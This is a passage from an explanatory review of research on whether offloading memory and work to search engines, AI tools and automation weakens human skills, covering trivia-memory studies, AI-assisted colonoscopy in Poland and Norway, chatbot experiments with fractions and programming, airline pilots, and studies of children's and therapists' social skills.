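The other three experiments tested memory. Participants typed trivia statements, such as one giving the international dialling code for Antarctica, into a computer. The researchers varied whether participants expected the computer to save or erase the statements.

In the second experiment, people who expected the computer to erase the statements remembered more of them. In the third, participants were told after each statement that the computer had saved or erased it, and were sometimes given the name of a folder, such as "Facts". They then read a list of the statements, some slightly altered, and had to spot the changes. They did best on the statements they thought had been erased. In the fourth, people remembered the folders better than the statements, so someone might forget the dialling code for Antarctica but know that it was in "Facts".

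Camerer and colleagues did not repeat any of these three. FORRT lists one replication of the 2011 paper, marked as failed. That result concerns only the colour test, though a reader could easily think it applies to the whole paper.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz tried to replicate the saving effect in 2021. Participants first practised with a computer that saved files reliably for some of them and unreliably for others. Those who had seen it work remembered less of what it saved than of what it deleted, as Sparrow and colleagues had found. Those who had seen it fail showed no such difference. In a second experiment, the effect appeared again among people with a reliable computer, and it held across ten topics.

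McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* treats this as a problem for the original study, because Sparrow's participants had no practice run and so should not have needed one to show the effect. That objection seems weak. The people who showed no effect had watched the computer lose files, which would make anyone try harder to remember. Sparrow's students had no particular reason to distrust the computer, and people who trust it should remember less. The effect is probably real, although replications by several other laboratories would help confirm it.

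The effect may have little to do with Google. The British Psychological Society pointed out when the paper appeared that the experiments did not involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. If so, the effect is as old as writing, although people can now store more and retrieve it faster.

People who know more may be less susceptible to the effect than people who know less, according to *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis by Chen and Yang (2024). This resembles the result for multiplication, where help did less harm to people who had already learned something. The meta-analysis also found that the effect is more likely when people browse on a phone than on a computer.

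### Looking twice or remembering

In everyday life, people can choose how much to offload, but trivia experiments usually don't give them that choice. Someone copying a recipe, for example, can read and remember a whole step or look back at the page for every ingredient. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) built a task around this choice and ran three experiments with 172 people in each.

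Participants used a tablet to copy an arrangement of 12 pictures of everyday objects from one window to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could look back at the original often and copy a few pictures each time, or look longer and copy many. For half of the participants, the original took two seconds to open, which made looking back inconvenient. After 20 arrangements and a couple of unrelated tests, everyone took a surprise test in which they had to rebuild the arrangements from memory.

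The second experiment used arrangements of eight pictures, and half the participants knew from the start that they would take a memory test. The times in the table leave out the two-second waits.

| Condition | Looks at the model per arrangement | Time per arrangement | Pictures later put in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (12 pictures)** | | | |
| No wait | 3.6 | 49 s | 5.9 |
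| Two-second wait | 2.3 | 55 s | 7.1 |
| **Experiment 2 (8 pictures)** | | | |
| No wait, test not announced | 2.5 | 29 s | 4.2 |
| No wait, test announced | 2.0 | 33 s | 5.2 |
| Two-second wait, test not announced | 1.7 | 34 s | 5.2 |
| Two-second wait, test announced | 1.5 | 37 s | 6.3 |

In the first experiment, people who could look back freely finished about 10% faster than those who had to wait two seconds to look, and made no more mistakes, but they later placed about one fewer picture correctly. The wait might have helped the slower group by giving them time to rehearse. Grinschgl and colleagues ran a statistical analysis, which suggested that most of the benefit came from looking back less. They randomly assigned the wait but not the number of looks, so the analysis makes rehearsal a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

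People who expected the test looked back at the model less often and remembered about one more picture per arrangement than people who didn't. But even among those who expected it, people who could open the model without waiting placed 5.2 pictures correctly, compared with 6.3 for those who had to wait. People seem to have been tempted by the easy access even when they had a good reason to memorise the pictures.

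In the third experiment, participants could not choose how much to offload. Some had to offload as much as the task allowed, and those who also knew about the memory test avoided almost all of the loss. This suggests that using an aid does not in itself prevent learning. Perhaps people who need to hold very little in mind can put the spare effort into learning the pictures if they want to. But people usually save a phone number so that they won't have to learn it, and they don't expect to be tested on it.

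### What offloading frees up

Saving information on a computer can make it easier to learn something new. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, also at Santa Cruz, asked volunteers to study a list of eight words in a computer file, then either save the file or close it without saving. The volunteers then studied a second list. Those who had saved the first file remembered more of the second list, Scientific American reports.

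The benefit depended on trust, as the harm to memory does in the trivia experiments. In a follow-up with 48 students, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, the benefit vanished when the students heard that the saved file might not be there later. It also vanished when the first file held only two words. This is probably because old words get in the way of remembering new ones, so people benefit when they trust the computer with a long list and put it out of mind, whereas a two-word list is too short to get in the way.

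Offloading also helps people do the task at hand. In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026), Burnett and Richmond combined experiments in which people could use external aids to support their memory. The benefit was larger when people had to use the aid than when they could choose, which may mean that people given the choice rely on their memory too much to get the best results. Offloading also made people's scores more alike, especially among adults and in tasks that involve remembering to do something later.

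With decent reminders, people with poor memories can do nearly as well as other people. This also means that aided performance can be a misleading measure of skill, since two colleagues who never miss a meeting may differ greatly in how many they would miss without their phones.

### Forgetting a number and losing the ability to learn one

Anna doesn't know her sister's phone number because it is saved in her phone. Thirty years ago she would have known it, and probably a dozen others. Not having memorized the number doesn't mean she would now take longer to learn a new one. That would mean her ability to remember had weakened, which is a much more serious claim.

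In the trivia and picture studies above, researchers tested people on the same items they had just offloaded, within a single session. They didn't test how well people learned something new unaided after six months with or without a search engine. The results are closer to the finding that people learn less about a route when GPS directs them than to the claim that GPS ruins their sense of direction.

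Public discussion often confuses relying on a device with losing the ability to remember. The McGill Office for Science and Society traces the medical-sounding phrase "digital amnesia" to surveys by Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity firm. Kaspersky asked people whether they used their phones as a form of memory, whether they had antivirus software and whether they made backups. The answers show that many people rely on their phones, but not that they are unable to remember without them.

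Storm has made a better argument for a wider loss. In an article from UC Santa Cruz (2018), Storm says that people who get used to Google retrieve things from their own memory less often, and so miss "an important learning experience". In Storm's view, the effort of retrieval helps people connect facts into larger structures, and an easy search lets them skip that effort. Vallor makes the same argument about practice for moral skill.

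Part of this argument has experimental support. According to Storm's summary of the research, using the internet to find some information can affect how much a person relies on it to find other information. This change of habit could well reduce practice at recalling facts. But researchers have yet to show that less practice at recalling some facts makes people worse at learning and recalling unrelated ones. Recalling a fact makes it easier to recall again, but may do little for the rest of memory.

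To test whether search engines weaken memory, researchers could ask half of a large group to try to answer every question from memory before searching, and let the other half search immediately. After six months, both halves would learn new material without devices and take a test on it a week later. If the people who had searched immediately did worse, that would be evidence that their memory was weaker.

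People could be worse off even if that trial found nothing. Someone who looks up every fact and memorizes none may have an excellent memory but know very little. People use what they know to understand new things and notice mistakes. For example, a shopkeeper who knows roughly what 19 times 21 is will notice a keying error when the calculator shows 3,990, but one who doesn't may charge the customer ten times too much.

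## Do people lose skills when AI does part of their work or study?

AI systems can take over more of a task than a calculator does, such as pointing out a growth on a doctor's screen or solving a maths problem from start to finish. Several research teams have tested how well people perform without AI after using it. Students and programmers often learn less when AI does a task for them, and they seem to do better when they use it for hints or explanations. It is less clear whether AI weakens skills that people already have. The best-known evidence that it does comes from doctors in Poland, but a larger study in Norway did not find the same decline.

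### Fewer growths found at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of doctors' performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can analyse the video as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen, which generally helps doctors find more adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't.

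Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who get used to this help do worse without it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% (226 of 795) of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

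It would be surprising if the 19 doctors had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma after so little help from AI. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. The data include 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per doctor, not counting the first 100 procedures at each clinic.

They may have looked less carefully, though. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI. Patients would be worse off either way, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again immediately, without the retraining that a lost skill requires.

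The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the study's colonoscopies before they introduced AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The gap could be chance, but if the AI helped at all, it suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

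The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, they divided patients only into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. The later patients were a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over compared with 15% of those under 60. But more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so not every change in the patients would have reduced the number of adenomas found.

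Zhou also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would show whether they had started to hurry. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) seems right to class the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

### No lasting change in Norway

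Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

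With AI, the less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%. It made no clear difference to the experienced doctors. After the AI was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start, allowing for differences between the doctors. Of the six experienced doctors, three found growths less often than before and three found them more often.

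| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the "after" period was | While doctors still used AI on other days | Once doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A growth of at least 5 mm |
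| Finds without AI, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

The timing could explain much of the difference. The Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. This would make sense if the Polish doctors had become less careful but were as able as ever.

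The researchers also counted different things. In Poland, doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas (those that are large or otherwise closer to cancer) per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the change, so any growths they were missing were probably small. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, so it might not have captured a similar decline.

The Norwegian study is larger, but it could still have missed a moderate loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The Polish results are compatible with a fall of as little as 1.6 percentage points, so a true fall of two to five points would fit both studies.

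The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The three who had found growths most often at the start did 71% of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase, up from 41% in the first. That is probably why the apparent rise in how often the group found growths, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. In the last phase, more patients also came with symptoms, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a group in which doctors find few growths. This change could have hidden some harm from the AI, and so could what these doctors learned from about 17 more months of practice.

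A comparison with Norway counts against gradual skill loss as an explanation for the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, more than four times as many as the Polish doctors did in the data. If each assisted procedure wore away some skill, the Norwegians should have lost more than the Polish doctors.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (October 2025) describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years. Across more than 4,700 colonoscopies, the doctors did not get worse at working without AI, and those who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients got better. Some of the researchers had developed the AI system, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons besides using AI. Still, experienced doctors now seem unlikely to suffer a large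 and lasting loss of skill, though a smaller drop remains quite possible during months when they use AI only on some days.

None of these studies compared the doctors with similar doctors who worked over the same months and had never had AI. A health service could make this comparison fairly easily by introducing AI at some clinics a year before others, in random order.

### Doctors who trained with AI

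In one small study, doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better afterwards than those who had learned without it, although trainees would seem to be at greater risk because they have no established skill to fall back on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors from each group on the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did after training, all without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%.

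Orzeszko and colleagues think that trainees learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly from the system's frequent alerts, including the false ones. This is plausible because the AI marks a spot, but the trainee still has to look at it and decide whether it is a growth, so each alert prompts them to practice. The doctors who had trained with AI also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, although the times are missing for 38% of procedures.

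The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and the number of doctors matters more. Trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36% in earlier work that the researchers cite, so a five-point gap could easily come from which three doctors happened to train with AI. The six also learned from different mentors, and nobody measured their skill during training.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

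Most chatbot experiments are much shorter than the colonoscopy studies, but they have a big advantage because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

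People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. The GPT-5 users also skipped more of these problems, 20% compared with 11%.

The difference in the first experiment is probably too large because of how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, as well as a few who failed an attention check. People with GPT-5 could solve enough problems by copying its answers, so the researchers excluded 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, and weak solvers were more likely to stay in the AI group.

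In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, then took that away too, so that both groups had to adjust to a change on the screen. The gap between the groups shrank but didn't disappear. In the third experiment, people answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

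| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: had used AI / had not | Skipped: had used AI / had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In the second experiment, the difference in skipping is small enough to be chance. In the other two, people who had used AI clearly skipped more problems. Skipped problems count as unsolved, which explains only part of their lower scores. In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%.

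The second experiment assigned access to GPT-5 at random, so it is good evidence that having access caused the lower scores. But the drop isn't atrophy, because these adults had learned fractions years earlier and wouldn't lose that skill in 15 minutes. It is better explained by differences in practice. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while people who had copied their answers had missed that practice.

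Their expectations may also have changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, doing it by hand starts to feel slow and tiresome. That would be a loss of willingness, which could pass quickly. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

The result matters more for someone who is still learning. A ten-year-old who copies every answer for a year may never learn fractions, and will then struggle with algebra.

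### Answers, hints and explanations

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used GPT-5. Most of them (61%) had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications (27%) solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the comparison group. Compared with their own scores on the easy problems at the start, the people who had asked for answers did 11 percentage points worse, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications did 5 points better.

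People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless and answers are not. Those who chose hints may have been more interested in the problems or better at them. The remaining 12% of the AI group give reason to suspect this. They said they hadn't used GPT-5 at all, so they had done much the same as the comparison group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems. The AI can hardly have made them better at fractions, so people who were already good at fractions probably didn't bother with it. Those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but problems that easy may not separate good solvers from average ones.

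An experiment with high school students gives better evidence, because the researchers varied the kind of help. According to Liu and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found that students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version set up as a tutor, which supported students through the work, reduced the harm but did not remove it. So the design of the AI seems to matter, as well as the character of its users.

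Programmers show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code), some with AI and some without. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster at the task.

Shen and Tamkin also studied recordings of the developers' screens. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, developers who stayed engaged with the work tended to learn as usual, while those who handed it to the AI learned less. The developers chose their own approach, as Liu's participants did, so the approach may not have caused this difference. The AI group's lower average score doesn't have this problem, because developers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Since they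 didn't already know the library, the lower score is evidence that people may fail to acquire a new skill, not that they lose an existing one.

AI can also help people learn. The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been given an AI assistant while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

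This result does not fit well with the idea that AI in general makes people learn less. An assistant that explains a concept three different ways may be better than a textbook, and it can help people continue when they would otherwise be stuck. Whether AI helps or harms the average learner may depend on how many people in the group use it for explanations. In Liu's experiment, more than twice as many people wanted answers as wanted hints, but the participants had little reason to care about fractions.

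Using AI can also leave people remembering less of what they produce. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of their own code. Straight afterwards, 85% of those who had worked alone got a line right, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, while the figure for the others was still 4%. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which would help them remember, but spending less time on the work is part of delegating it.

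As with reminders, scores with help can be a poor guide to unaided skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently scored better with AI than they did once they had to work alone. People who had asked the AI for help went on to solve 3.42 puzzle items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

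### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than people have used chatbots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The researchers first tested hand-flying by having 16 pilots follow a route with the autopilot on, then with only a display that showed which way to steer, and finally with neither. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying with both turned off, but most still did it well. On the way in to the airport, they strayed from 15% of their assigned speeds without any help and 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had to break off a landing and climb away,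 they did better without help, missing 2 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 12 of 32 with the steering display.

The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that automation usually does for them than with hand-flying. In one test of that thinking, Casner and colleagues secretly turned off the warnings that normally alert pilots to a failed instrument, then made instruments fail. They also had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training and none had practised recently. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon, but the pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along a route that the computer was following, their altitude errors averaged under 1,000 feet.

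An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and noticing that something was wrong. This is stronger evidence of atrophy than the 747 study, because the researchers knew how good the pilots had been before the break. But stopping completely is more extreme than typical AI use, since most people who delegate work to AI still do some of it themselves.

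How pilots use automation also seems to matter. Casner and colleagues asked pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew with no help. How well pilots did on the thinking tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while they used automation. The researchers conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing and check its work. Another possible explanation is that pilots who were already better at navigation found it more interesting to follow.

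Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown older aircraft throughout, so they could not tell how many of the pilots' mistakes the same people would have made twenty years earlier. The chatbot studies followed people only briefly. Liu and colleagues had a proper comparison group but tested people after a quarter of an hour, and Contractor and Reyes tested theirs again after a week. Nobody has yet spent a career working with ChatGPT, which has been available for only four years.

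## Do social skills fade when people get less practice with one another?

If Anna confides in a chatbot, her sister gets less practice at comforting people. That will weaken her sister's skill only if people have to keep comforting others to stay good at it. Several groups of researchers have studied this question without involving AI. They have tested children at a camp without screens, compared children who started school twelve years apart, tested preschoolers before and after the pandemic lockdowns, and followed therapists for years.

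The results give only modest support to the idea that social skills fade with less practice. Young children may be slower to understand other people's minds when their social lives are disrupted. But there is little sign that American children became worse at getting along with each other as screens spread. Years of extra practice don't seem to make therapists better at helping their patients, perhaps because they seldom find out exactly what they did wrong.

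### Five days at camp

*Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills* (Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues, 2014) tested 105 children aged about twelve from one state school in Southern California. Fifty-one of them spent five days at a nature camp that banned phones, computers and television, where they shared cabins, hiked and built emergency shelters together. The other 54 went to school as usual and kept their devices. Both groups normally spent about four and a half hours a day texting, watching television and playing video games.

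On Monday and again on Friday, the children looked at 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and wrote down whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. They also watched short scenes with the speech removed and described what each character felt.

| | Camp, Monday | Camp, Friday | School, Monday | School, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 48 faces | 14.0 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
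| Score on scenes without speech | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

The campers improved more on both tests. On the faces, though, the two groups finished less than half an error apart, so the campers gained more mostly because they started out worse. Jarrett (2014), in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?*, points out that they had only caught up. They took the first test straight after getting off the bus, when they may have been too excited or nervous to concentrate. Jarrett also suggests that the other children may have been tired by the end of a school week, which could explain why they did no better on the scenes.

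The researchers compared one year's class with the next instead of assigning children to the camp at random. This matters less than it might, because the school sent the whole class, not just the children who were keen to go. A bigger problem is that the week at camp differed from the week at school in many ways. Uhls and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of living in a group, being in nature and having no screens. They think the extra face-to-face time mattered most, which is plausible, but the children at school were also with their classmates all day.

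If the camp did help, the children were more likely paying closer attention to faces they could already read, since five days seems too short to rebuild an ability that had declined over years. In that case, any harm from their screens was easy to reverse. The researchers didn't test the children again after they went home, so the gain may have disappeared just as quickly.

### Children before and after smartphones

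Comparing generations would make a slow loss of skill easier to see. *Tech not hurting social skills of 'kids these days'* (2020), a press release from Ohio State University, describes how the sociologist Douglas Downey came to do this. He told his son that the son's generation had terrible social skills, probably from looking at screens. His son asked how he knew, and after the argument Downey decided to make the comparison.

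In *Kids These Days*, Downey and Gibbs (2020) used a US government survey that follows children from the start of kindergarten to the end of fifth grade, when they are about eleven. It followed 19,150 children who started kindergarten in 1998, before Facebook existed, and 13,400 who started in 2010, the year the first iPad came out. Teachers rated the children six times on skills such as making friends, getting along with people who are different from them and controlling their temper.

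Teachers rated the later group's social skills about the same as the earlier group's or slightly higher. Parents' ratings, which stopped at the end of first grade, showed a similar pattern. Within each group, children who spent a lot of time on screens developed much like those who spent little. The exception was children who went on gaming and social networking sites many times a day, whose social skills were slightly lower. Being online may have replaced more of their time with friends, but children who get on badly with their classmates also have more reason to go online.

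Teachers' standards may have changed. A teacher in 2015 probably judged each child against others she had taught recently, so if all children had become a little worse at sharing and taking turns, the average rating might have stayed the same. The comparison between heavy and light screen users avoids this problem, because the same generation of teachers rated both groups. Both comparisons would miss serious damage from screens only if screens had harmed light users about as much as heavy users and teachers hadn't noticed.

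Another limitation is that screen time usually peaks in the teens, after the study had ended (MinnPost, 2020). It is also unclear how much practice the later children had lost. A child who swaps cartoons for a tablet talks to people no less than before. Uhls and colleagues cite a study in which American children's playtime away from screens fell by 20% between 1997 and 2003, but some of that play would have been solitary.

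Even so, this is better evidence than the teachers' testimony that Turkle relays. Downey and Gibbs also relied on teachers, but those teachers rated thousands of individual children in two periods, and many of the teachers presumably shared Downey's low opinion of the young. The study provides no evidence about chatbots, which these children didn't have.

### Students' ratings of their own empathy

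The best-known evidence of a decline comes from questionnaires. Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing, in *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2010), combined 72 samples of American students, 13,737 people in all, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Students' ratings of their concern for others fell the most, followed by their ratings of how often they try to see things from someone else's point of view. Most of the fall came after 2000. Students' scores for getting absorbed in fictional characters and for becoming distressed in emergencies did not change.

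News stories reported a 40% fall in empathy, and a university press release that NonProfit PRO published in 2024 repeats the figure. *Psycho kids today*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, shows that the scores fell much less. The average score for concern fell from 4.06 to 3.64, about 10%, and the average for perspective-taking fell from 3.66 to 3.36, about 8%. Percentage changes in a questionnaire score don't mean much, so it is more useful to compare the fall with the usual differences between students. By that measure it was fairly large, at about 0.65 standard deviations for concern and 0.44 for perspective-taking. The average student in 2009 rated their own concern for others lower than about three quarters of students had in 1979.

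Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, found that the trend then reversed, with both scores rising since 2009. Two large national surveys that asked young people similar questions showed the same rise, so unusual student samples probably don't explain it. According to the press release, empathy had nearly returned to its 1970s level by 2018.

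The scores fell mostly before young Americans had smartphones and rose during the decade when nearly all of them got one, which is evidence against blaming smartphones for the decline. However, in a conference poster, *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?*, Vitaglione and Van Allen (2024) reported that among 178 students the emotional side of empathy had recovered but the cognitive side, which covers perspective-taking, had continued to fall. If those students answered after 2018, both results could be right, but the sample is too small to tell us much about the whole country.

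Konrath and colleagues also found that empathy scores were higher in periods when young people were lonelier. If empathy depended on practice, and lonely young people see fewer people, scores should have been lower in those periods. Konrath suggests that lonely people may want connection more.

However, these scores don't measure skill. People report whether they try to imagine how things look to their friends, which is closer to willingness than to ability, since someone can try every day and usually guess wrong. People may also answer as they think they should. Language Log cites a 1983 review in which women rated themselves as much more empathic than men did, but the difference disappeared when researchers measured bodily reactions or discreetly watched people's expressions. Perhaps students in 2009 were less eager to describe themselves as caring than students in 1979 or 2018. Neither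 the fall in scores nor the recovery is good evidence about whether social skills fade.

### Preschoolers after the lockdowns

The pandemic reduced contact between people far more abruptly than smartphones did. Many studies of children in lockdown measured mood or behaviour, but a group in California was already testing a social skill when the pandemic began.

*The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood* (Scott, Nguyentran and Sullivan, 2024) began as a study of how family income and education relate to children's thinking. The researchers had tested 41 children by March 2020, when the state told people to stay at home. They resumed in September 2021 and tested another 55. All the children were between three and a half and five and a half years old.

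The tests measured whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one, an experimenter showed the child a crayon box, opened it to reveal sticking plasters, and asked what a puppet who hadn't looked inside would think it held. A child who doesn't yet understand false beliefs says "plasters". In an easier test, a girl puts an apple in a box or basket and leaves, her brother takes the apple away, and the child has to say where she will look for it. Before the pandemic, 79% of the children got this test right, about the same as two-and-a-half-year-olds in earlier studies.

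Children tested after the lockdowns did worse on both kinds of test than those tested earlier, but the drop was statistically significant only in the half whose parents had less education and income. The two groups did about equally well on tests of language and self-control, and the later group was no worse at remembering what had happened in the stories. So the problem seems to have been specific to understanding what other people believe.

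Scott and colleagues suggest several causes. Children had fewer playmates while nurseries were closed, and they may have watched more television. Parents under strain also talk less to their children and ask them fewer questions about what people think or feel. Better-off children must have lost playmates too, yet they showed no clear drop, so losing playmates probably isn't the whole explanation. Perhaps their parents, some of whom were working from home, made up for the loss by talking with them more.

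This is the most direct evidence here that a skill suffers when children's social lives are disrupted, but it is not strong. Splitting 96 children by date and family background leaves about two dozen in each group, so a few unusual children could change the result. The researchers also tested different children before and after, and had no record of how much time any of them spent with other people.

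Two studies of preschoolers leave it unclear whether lockdown harmed children's social behaviour. *The impact of lockdown on child adjustment* found that lockdown made children's emotional symptoms worse but had no significant direct effect on prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing. *Changes in social behavioral developmental risks in preschool children*, which followed more than 700 children from 2019 to 2020, notes that earlier studies of social behaviour in lockdown had reached different conclusions. Some of those studies covered only about a month, and others took their first measurements after lockdown had started, so they had no earlier behaviour to compare with.

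If the Californian result is right, the children failed to learn a skill on time, and they may since have caught up. This is very weak evidence about adults. The preschoolers missed out on company at the age when children learn that other people can be wrong. Anna's sister learned that decades ago, and a year at home would not make her forget it. She might be out of practice at subtler things, such as noticing when someone wants to change the subject, but a test with a crayon box couldn't detect that.

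### Therapists who have seen hundreds of patients

If practice keeps social skills strong, people who practice far more than others should be especially good at them. Psychotherapists spend their working days listening to people in distress and trying to help, and some clinics record how their patients do.

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large American university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Before each session, patients answered 45 questions about their distress, relationships and how they were coping with work or study. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists did not routinely get the hardest cases.

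Therapy helped patients improve by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, but that average shrank by 0.012 with each additional year of a therapist's experience (95% interval 0.004 to 0.021). Goldberg and colleagues translate this as one fewer successful outcome a year for every 148 patients. The decline remained when they accounted for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, how busy the therapists were and how much experience the therapists started with.

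The decline is too small to matter much to patients, but it is surprising that therapists did not improve on average. Results improved over time for 67 of the 170 therapists, but half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, so many of these individual trends are probably due to chance. Experience did seem to slightly reduce the number of patients who left after only one or two sessions.

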